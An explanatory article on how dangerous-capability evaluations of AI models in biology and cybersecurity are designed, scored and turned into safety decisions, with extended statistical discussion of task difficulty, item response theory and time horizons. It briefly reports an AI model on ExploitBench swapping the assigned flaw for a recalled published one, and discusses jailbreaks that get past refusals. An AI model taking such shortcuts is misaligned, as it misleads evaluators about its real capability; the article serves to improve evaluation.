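# Task difficulty and item response theory in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

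## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and how is its score used?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of the systems tested are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The tests mainly cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, though OpenAI also tests whether its models could speed up AI research. Developers run the tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a long report released with the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a standard for such reports in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, count the tests among the key components of the companies' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

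*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. Being good at biology or hacking therefore does not by itself make a model dangerous. For example, someone who learns how uranium enrichment works from a model still lacks the centrifuges to do it.

Evaluators start from a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, has two for biology. In one, a novice tries to make a known pathogen, and in the other, an expert tries to make a new one. The threat model largely determines what to test. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for the novice, especially the tacit knowledge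 that people pick up by working in a lab, so its tests for that case are mostly about working out why an experiment failed.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. The person without the system can normally still use a search engine and whatever else is publicly available, so a model that only repeats what a search would find gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model ever emits dangerous content and whether it meaningfully increases the harm its users can do.

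A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to test at the highest system settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps). If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), testers should also try fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Even then, OpenAI regards any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

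Most evaluations consist of items, which are single questions or tasks that testers score separately. If several AI models attempt the same items, the results form a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. A model's headline score is usually the average of its row. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use the whole table to estimate each AI model's ability and each item's difficulty.

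### The main kinds of test

Multiple-choice tests are easy to run at scale because a program can mark them. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting with four choices each, so blind guessing would earn about 25%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, uses a stricter format in its 322 virology questions. Each offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false one. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a blind guess is unlikely to be right. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%.

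In an open troubleshooting question, the model reads a laboratory procedure and a description of the failed result, then has to write what went wrong or how to fix it, with no answer options to choose from. OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from a public set, ProtocolQA, into this form because it is harder and closer to real use. For a second set, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and added three questions to each. None of these procedures is available online, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

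In cybersecurity, the standard item comes from hacking competitions. Testers plant a secret string, the flag, inside a target system, and the model has to break in and read it. Scoring rules differ between task sets. In ExploitGym, a public set of 869 tasks, a model gets no credit for partial progress, and a second model checks that it used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. ExploitBench, another public set, awards credit for up to 16 stages on the way to a full exploit (a working attack on a software flaw). OpenAI has retired its own competition-style set because its models had saturated it, meaning they scored so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguished them.

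Longer exercises put the model in a simulated network or a similar environment and require it to carry out a whole operation, which means finding a way in, moving from machine to machine, and reaching a goal. The security company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long-horizon offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. A reader would get a rather different picture of the model depending on which figure they saw.

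Of these methods, only trials with human participants measure uplift directly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a systematic comparison of how people perform a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone. Because doing a task once affects how a person does it again, researchers usually compare separate groups, often assigned at random. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of a trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. The trial gave one group of novices access to several leading models for biosecurity knowledge tasks, and gave a similar group only ordinary internet search.

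In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Amazon researchers measure help with drafting a plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing plan, and they fix in advance what result would count as uplift. A trial still measures only the task its participants perform. CSIS points out that people who write a better protocol have not made anything by doing so, and a trial in which 153 people worked in a laboratory found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the multistage work.

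Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model freely for dangerous behavior. This is good at finding a first example of a problem, but according to the Amazon researchers, it is not by itself a stable basis for deciding whether access to the model helps a population of non-experts.

### What a model can do and what it agrees to do

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and many "safety benchmarks" measure how well that training worked. A model's refusal rate describes its behavior, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusal, either with a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks the model into complying) or by retraining published weights. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra is also much better at hacking, so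 treating a higher refusal rate as a sign of lower capability would rank the two models in the wrong order.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has questioned refusal rates even as a measure of behavior. In a November 2026 paper, it argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may miss what models do in real conversations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

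The two quantities also get mixed up within capability tests. If a model declines to answer a virology question, the marking program records a failure, although the model may have known the answer. Astra scored 63.33% on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, the equivalent of 38 right answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete safe answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%, or 54 out of 60. The result on roughly a quarter of the questions therefore depended on the rule for marking these responses. SecureBio excludes refused questions in its own testing, which would give about 86% here if the original marking treated all the refusals as failures.

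OpenAI's rule gives a deliberately conservative upper bound, since a model that refuses a question might also have been unable to answer it correctly. It is cleaner to test a "helpful-only" version, one without the refusal training, as OpenAI does for its most demanding biology tests. The helpful-only version does not always score higher. On one protein-prediction task it scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI took the higher score as its result.

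### How a score becomes a decision

A developer's safety framework is a document that sets capability thresholds in advance and specifies safeguards for each. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such commitments remain voluntary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical.

The thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. A model is at the High level in biology if it can give meaningful help to novices who want to create known severe threats. No benchmark measures that, so OpenAI picks several tests that seem relevant and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, in this case based on human experts' performance. Astra's results on the four tests for the High level were as follows.

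| Test | Items | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (SecureBio) | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above the threshold, but only two would have been above it on the unadjusted scores. The company concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. Going from "three out of four" to "High" requires judgment, as does setting some of the thresholds. OpenAI describes setting thresholds for three newer tests of the Critical level as difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra crossed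 none of the Critical thresholds in biology, so OpenAI kept the safeguards for the High level and required no stricter ones.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1 it announced that Astra met the threshold.

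Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench was part of the case, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had been trained on some of the flaws, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones. OpenAI's experts then watched Astra attack real software and gave it no hints. Astra had a working exploit for a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser build Astra had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that release.

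Because of the designation, OpenAI at first opened Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went through the same procedure in November. According to its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is again Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and is the first OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

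Anthropic uses a similar scheme with different names. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as having reached CB-1, which concerns the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It bases the second judgment on weaknesses that limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts.

### The two inferences

Developers thus argue from scores in two directions. When a model succeeds, they take the success as evidence of danger. This reasoning is fairly direct, since one verified exploit against a hardened browser shows that the model can produce one, but it can still go wrong. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, already published flaw and used it to take full control of the program. Some of its perfect score therefore probably reflects recall.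 In biology, correctly answering a question about a failed experiment is also far from making a weapon, which is why OpenAI's High designation there is precautionary.

Developers use a model's failures to argue that it is safe in some respect because it cannot do what the harm requires. OpenAI relies on this inability argument for Critical biology, and Anthropic relies on it for CB-2. The argument needs stronger evidence than the argument from success does, because a failure has more possible causes. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers of a system card often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the limits of the model, weak elicitation or active safeguards. Under their standard, developers should state which results would "rule in" a capability and which would "rule out" one. Ruling out a capability has proved hard in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies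 released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The inability argument also depends on which items the model failed. Astra's adjusted score on the open-ended ProtocolQA questions would be the same 45% whether it had missed every problem on which a novice gets stuck or none of them.

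## What does an average score hide, and what does a breakdown by difficulty show?

Suppose two AI models attempt the same ten hacking tasks, numbered from easiest to hardest. Their response matrix looks like this.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |

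Model A and Model B both score 60% on ten tasks numbered from easiest to hardest. Model A solves the six easiest, while Model B solves the four easiest and the two hardest. Whether that difference matters depends on the threat model. If an attack requires the skill in task 10, only Model B can supply it. If the attack also requires the skill in task 5, neither model can carry it out alone, although an attacker with access to both could. The scores alone don't show which tasks each model solved, because all 210 possible sets of six tasks give 60%.

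The breakdown also shows that Model B fails middling tasks but solves the hardest ones, a suspicious pattern that its average score hides. The model may have an unusual mix of skills, or its training data may have included the solutions to tasks 9 and 10. OpenAI suspected similar contamination in Astra's results on ExploitBench.

### When the total is enough

An average score loses no information if every model solves all the tasks up to some difficulty and none beyond it. The sociologist Louis Guttman described this pattern in the 1940s, and it is now called a Guttman scale. With ten tasks, it allows only 11 rows of results, one for each total from 0 to 10. A model that solves six tasks must have solved tasks 1 to 6, so Model A fits the scale and Model B does not.

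Real results usually fit a Guttman scale only loosely. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ranked the 47 tasks of BountyBench, a test built on flaws in real software, from easiest to hardest. The best result they knew of on its hardest mode, in which the model has to find the flaw itself, came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. On a perfect Guttman scale, it would have solved tasks 1 to 5, but it solved only two of those. Some of this mismatch may come from the ranking itself, since BountyBench has no difficulty ratings and Murray and colleagues produced theirs with AI assistance.

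Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench*, a published response matrix, contains smaller reversals. It covers eight models from 2024 on the 40 hacking-competition tasks of the Cybench test, with partial credit for the share of each task's steps that a model completed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, 0.257, and Claude 3 Opus came fourth with 0.196. But on a task called Missing Bits, Claude 3 Opus completed two-thirds of the steps and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only half.

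### How the mix of items drives the score

An average score is a weighted sum of the model's success rates in each difficulty band (a group of items of similar difficulty). Each rate is weighted by the share of the test's items that fall in that band, so the average depends on how the test's writers distributed the items as well as on the model.

The shares can determine which of the two models above scores higher, even when the models themselves stay the same. If the test's author adds two more tasks that behave like tasks 5 and 6, Model A rises to 8 out of 12, or 67%, and Model B falls to 50%. If the author instead adds two tasks like 9 and 10, the scores swap.

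Adding easy tasks raises every score and narrows the gaps between them, and on a saturated test the gaps disappear. Suppose a test has ten easy and ten hard tasks. Model C solves all the easy ones and two of the hard ones, for 60%. Model D solves all the easy ones and six of the hard ones, for 80%. If we add twenty more easy tasks that both models solve, Model C scores 80% and Model D scores 90%. The gap has halved, although Model D is still three times as likely to solve a hard task.

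Esposito and Zhang (2026) put this into a formula in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. An item's power to separate the best current models is φ(b − f) × (1 − z), where b is the item's difficulty, f is the capability of those models, and z is how predictable the item has become, from 0 to 1, for example because it has leaked into training data. The curve φ has a single peak at zero, so an item separates the models best when its difficulty matches their capability, and contributes little when it is so easy that all of them solve it or so hard that none do. A test's validity, B, is the weighted sum of these values over all its items, and the random error in its scores has a variance proportional to 1/B². As models improve and the items stay the same, f rises above the difficulty of most items, B falls, and the scores become a less reliable measure of which model is better.

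Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ rather than measuring it. Their formula covers only how well a test separates models from each other. An item that every model fails doesn't help separate them, but the inability argument relies on such items.

### Hazard questions that models answer without the knowledge

Some items are easy for reasons unrelated to the hazard. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice test from 2024 that researchers use to estimate how much a model knows about dangerous subjects. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four choices each, so random guessing would score 25% on average.

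*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time. In the same paper, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, answered every question in all 24 possible orders of the four options and got 172 questions right in every order. When the prompt left out the question and showed only the options, the model still got 39 of those 172 right in every order.

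*Deep Ignorance* (2025) searched systematically for questions that models could answer from the options alone. Three larger models, shown only the answer options, scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. All three picked the right option on 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. One of the three, Llama 3.3, had a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it probably had not memorized the answers. *Deep Ignorance* removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as WMDP-Bio Robust.

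A model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 53% on the full set, but 73% on the questions that filtering removed and 43% on the rest. Filtering therefore cut its lead over random guessing from 28 points to 18. Some of the 405 removed questions do test knowledge, since a model that knows biology can sometimes recognize the only true statement among four without seeing the question. Some shortcuts probably remain in the filtered set, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models missed it.

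Shortcuts make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, so they mostly push safety decisions toward caution. They can still mislead people who are comparing models or checking whether a safeguard removed any knowledge.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench

Cybench measures each task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) used these times to sort the tasks into three bands. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks. Murray and colleagues put the overall score at 55% and also give approximate success rates by band. The task counts below follow Murray and colleagues' list, which has 42 tasks because Cybench's code repository contains two extra ones.

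| Band | First-solve time | Tasks in the list | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 21 minutes | 13 | about 99% |
| Medium | 21 to 90 minutes | 15 | about 50% |
| Hard | over 90 minutes | 14 | about 14% |

Sonnet 4.5 almost never failed an easy task and rarely solved a hard one, so the 55% average does not describe its performance at any level of difficulty. Weighting the three success rates by the number of tasks at each level gives 53%, close to the published score. The same rates would give 33% if Cybench had no easy tasks and 64% if it had twice as many easy tasks.

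The breakdown also shows where the models improved. According to Anthropic, the gains over its earlier models came largely on medium and hard tasks. One would expect this if the older models could already do most of the easy tasks, and it means the average understated the change on the tasks that were still difficult.

The success rate within a difficulty band is also an average, so it can hide differences between tasks. A rate of 14% on 14 tasks could mean that the model always solves two of them and never solves the other twelve, or that it has a one-in-seven chance of solving each task on any attempt. The difference matters when an attacker can try again. After thirty independent attempts per task, the first model would still have solved only two tasks, while the second would almost certainly have solved nearly all of them.

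Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, according to Anthropic's post on cyber defense, and just over 80% in thirty, according to the system card. So the model can often solve a task that it fails on a single attempt. But roughly a fifth of the tasks stayed unsolved after thirty attempts, so successes were spread unevenly within the difficulty bands, and the model apparently had little or no chance on some tasks.

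What counts as "hard" also depends on the test set. Anthropic tested the same model on 23 private challenges made with Irregular, which were meant to be substantially harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. The model scored near zero on the top level, called Expert. The Cybench results could not have shown this because Cybench had no difficulty band for such challenges.

Cybench is now too easy to distinguish the newest models. *Cybench*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's results on 35 of the tasks, lists single-attempt scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, instead describes the 100% for Opus 4.6 as the share of tasks solved at least once in thirty attempts, which is a weaker result than solving every task on every attempt.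 The critique also quotes Anthropic's conclusion about its cyber tests that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression."

Once a model succeeds on every task, a breakdown by difficulty is as uninformative as the average, because every band is at 100%. Only harder items can then provide more information. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at 0.83 and the best competing model in Anthropic's comparison at 0.67. Models can reach the maximum score on harder tests too, as Astra's 100% on ExploitBench shows. The same problem occurs outside hacking. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it no longer runs its automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them.

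### Reading a level off the curve

With enough items at each difficulty, a tester can draw a curve of success rate against difficulty instead of sorting results into three bands. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how the company runs each task several times, computes the percentage of successful attempts at each difficulty level, and plots that percentage against difficulty. The curve normally starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone in which the model succeeds some of the time, and ends near zero.

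Irregular then reduces the curve to a single number. It fixes a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finds the difficulty at which the curve falls to that rate. That difficulty is the model's capability level. Irregular concedes that this step loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one number.

The number depends heavily on the success rate chosen. An illustrative curve puts the chance of solving a task with a first-solve time of t minutes at 1/(1 + (t/45)²). This gives 95% at ten minutes, 50% at 45 minutes and 14% at 110 minutes, close to the Cybench results for Sonnet 4.5.

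| Success rate chosen | Capability level |
|---|---|
| 80% | 23 minutes |
| 50% | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 1% | about 7½ hours |

All four levels describe the same model, and the right one to use depends on how much failure an attacker can tolerate. Someone who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked needs only a low success rate. At 10% per attempt, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. An attacker who would be caught after the first failure needs a model that works nearly every time, so a rate of 80% or more fits better. A safety argument that uses the 50% level would understate what an attacker who can keep retrying can get from the model.

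The Cybench bands also show that a test may not include tasks hard enough to measure a model's level at a low cutoff. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 14% of tasks even in the hard band, so its curve never fell to 10%. A tester could conclude only that its level at the 10% cutoff was somewhere beyond 90 minutes. The 2 hours 15 minutes in the table comes from the formula I assumed for the illustration, not from the tasks.

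Success rates are even less certain in difficulty bands with few tasks. If a model solves five tasks in a band of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. If it solves one, the interval runs from about 2% to 40%. With a cutoff of 10%, a single task can decide whether the model reaches it. A model whose true rate is exactly 10% has a 35% chance of solving none of the ten, and even a model with a true rate of 25% has about a 6% chance of solving none. To estimate a rate near 10% to within five percentage points, a tester would need about 140 tasks in the band.

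Running the same ten tasks many times does not remove this error. It gives a precise estimate of how the model does on those ten tasks, but a developer wants to know how it would do on all the tasks of that difficulty that an attacker might face, and the ten are a small sample of those.

### What averages do well

An average over the whole test uses every item, so it is much more stable than the success rate in one difficulty band. For a model that solves 22 of 40 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 69%, which is a little over half as wide as the interval for 5 of 10 tasks in one band. These intervals often overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models, because the models attempt the same items and an unusually hard set lowers all their scores.

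Averages also tend to rank models correctly when the models differ by a lot. *Deep Ignorance* compared an ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model with two others trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. On all the WMDP questions, the ordinary model scored 53% and the filtered ones 40% and 41%. Without the shortcut questions, the scores were 43%, 35% and 34%. The ordinary model came first both times, so the average over all the questions correctly reflected the main result, that filtering had removed knowledge. The two filtered models switched order, but their scores were too close for the order to mean much.

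Sometimes the average and the breakdown give the same estimate. For their risk models, Murray and colleagues estimated the hardest Cybench task that Sonnet 4.5 could be expected to solve. They did this once from the overall score and twice from the difficulty bands, and called the results almost perfectly consistent. The overall score and one of the band methods gave the same task, which had a first-solve time of 45 minutes. The other band method, which counted only tasks the model solved reliably, gave a task with a first-solve time of 11 minutes.

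A breakdown requires sorting the items by difficulty, which an average does not, and the sorting can go wrong. Anthropic describes its Cybench difficulty bands as "very roughly assigned". The task Urgent has the third-shortest first-solve time on Murray and colleagues' list, but Stanford AIMS Lab reports a solve rate of 3% for it across eight models, compared with 69% for Packed Away, which took humans longer. The hardest items can also be the worst written. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and recommended keeping only four unchanged.

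## How is the difficulty of a task fixed?

Testers measure a task's difficulty using expert judgment, the task's structure, or attempts by people or AI models. These measures often disagree about the same task, so a claim that a model "fails on hard tasks" depends on which measure was used.

### Expert labels and step counts

The simplest method is to ask a specialist how hard the task is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has sorted cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. The levels are technical novice, apprentice, practitioner and expert, and an expert task typically requires ten or more years in the field. A specialist can label even a task that nobody has solved. But the label is still a guess, and the time people need to learn a skill is a poor guide to what will be hard for an AI model.

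Some test writers instead set difficulty by counting the steps a question takes. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) does this for 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Easy questions take one step, such as finding a figure in a passage. Medium questions involve several clauses or a calculation, and hard ones involve several regulations or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of the twelve models, so the labels did not match the order of difficulty for the other nine.

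Chance could account for part of this. Only 64 questions are labelled hard, so each model's score on them has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, enough to reverse the order of two bands that are close together. But the models largely had trouble with the same kinds of question, a pattern that the step count mostly failed to capture. On average they got 67% of the numerical questions right, against 84% of those about interpreting a rule. The marking program widened this gap somewhat, since it sometimes rejected a correct figure in an unexpected format. The one person Pall tested, who had no background in finance or law, also did worst on the numerical questions, with 9 right out of 16.

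Steps also vary too much to be a unit of difficulty. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole attack about 19% of the time. The same model would complete a three-step task less often, at most 10% of the time, if it succeeded at one of the steps only 10% of the time.

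### Pass rates and first-solve times

A human pass rate is the share of people who get an item right. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, along with official figures for how many candidates got each one wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people take the exam each year, so these rates are very precise. The examiners also roughly label each problem's difficulty by making it worth three or four points.

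The candidates' error rates predicted the AI models' results better than the points did. When models answered without extended reasoning, the error rates explained 27% of the variation in how often models solved a problem, and the points explained 15%. With extended reasoning, the figures were 18% and 5%. The comparison slightly favors the error rates because the points take only two values, which limits how much variation they can explain. The error rates still left most of the variation unexplained, so much of what makes a problem hard for a model differs from what makes it hard for a Korean student.

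Too few experts take virology tests to measure a question's pass rate precisely. Thirty-six experts took SecureBio's virology test. Even if all of them had answered a given question and half had got it right, the pass rate would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Pass rates also can't rank the questions that everyone fails, because those questions all have a pass rate of zero, though some may be much harder than others.

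Cybench uses first-solve times, which the competitions had already recorded. But these times describe only the fastest team. They get shorter when more or stronger teams enter, and they may include time a team spent on something else. Cybench's tasks come from four competitions with different entrants, so a first-solve time of 40 minutes may not indicate the same difficulty in each.

### Completion time and the time horizon

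METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

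METR uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It plots the model's results against human completion time and fits a logistic curve. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The illustrative curve for Sonnet 4.5 in the previous section had this form, with h = 45 minutes and k = 2. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/k), which is half the 50% horizon if k is 2 and a quarter of it if k is 1.

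A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The horizon is also a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at any single task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

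Difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

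The human times also contain errors, partly because METR averages only the successful attempts. If one professional finishes a task in two hours and three others give up after eight, METR records two hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, or how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any model's horizon in hours, but a developer checking whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs the horizon itself.

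Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. For example, programs score the tasks, and very few tasks penalize mistakes. The lack of penalties matters a lot for cyberattacks, because one mistake on a defended network can alert the owner. METR itself found that models did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research work than on benchmarks.

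### AISI's cyber version

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI calculates time horizons for a set of narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. With that limit, AISI estimates that Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

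In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

The token limit makes the models look weaker than they are. AISI imposes it to keep results comparable over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and found that performance there would probably keep improving with an even larger budget. An attacker can choose their own budget, so a safety argument should treat the 2.5-million-token horizon as a lower bound.

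### Where the clock runs out

Time horizons are least reliable for the longest tasks, because fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had already enlarged its task suite that January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). In May it added Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the enlarged suite.

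AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. These results put the models' horizons near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, but they can't show how far beyond.

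In November 2026, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks, for which the human completion times are estimates, and more open-ended ones. One open-ended task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' results useful.

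The longer the task, the harder it is to pay enough people to finish it. AISI has only a few human completion times for its six longest tasks. "Expert completion times" for longer tasks are therefore increasingly experts' guesses, which have the same weakness as expert labels.

### Difficulty from AI models' results

If many AI models have taken the same test, a tester can measure the difficulty of each task by its pooled pass rate, the share of models that succeed at it, with a lower rate meaning a harder task. This method needs no extra data, but the rate depends on which models tried the task. Suppose ten strong models attempt one task, ten weak models attempt another, and half of each group succeeds. Both tasks have a pass rate of 50%, although the first is much harder.

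In *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), about half the cells in the response matrix were empty, and pooled pass rates made Cybench tasks look much quicker for people than they had been. Item response theory, which accounts for which models attempted each task, did better. Its difficulty estimates explained 81% of the variation in human completion time (on a logarithmic scale) on METR's tasks and 45% on Cybench, though 92% of the predicted Cybench times were within a factor of two of the first-solve times.

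METR's tasks run from single computer operations to long engineering projects, and a range this wide makes a high figure easier to reach. Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, since difficulty can follow human time closely over the whole range even if it hardly does so within that stretch.

Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, because models' results can't give a reliable difficulty for them. A task that the next model will solve and one that no model will solve for years both currently have a failure rate of 100%. Leaving these tasks out is sensible for predicting how long tasks take humans, but the inability argument relies on them.

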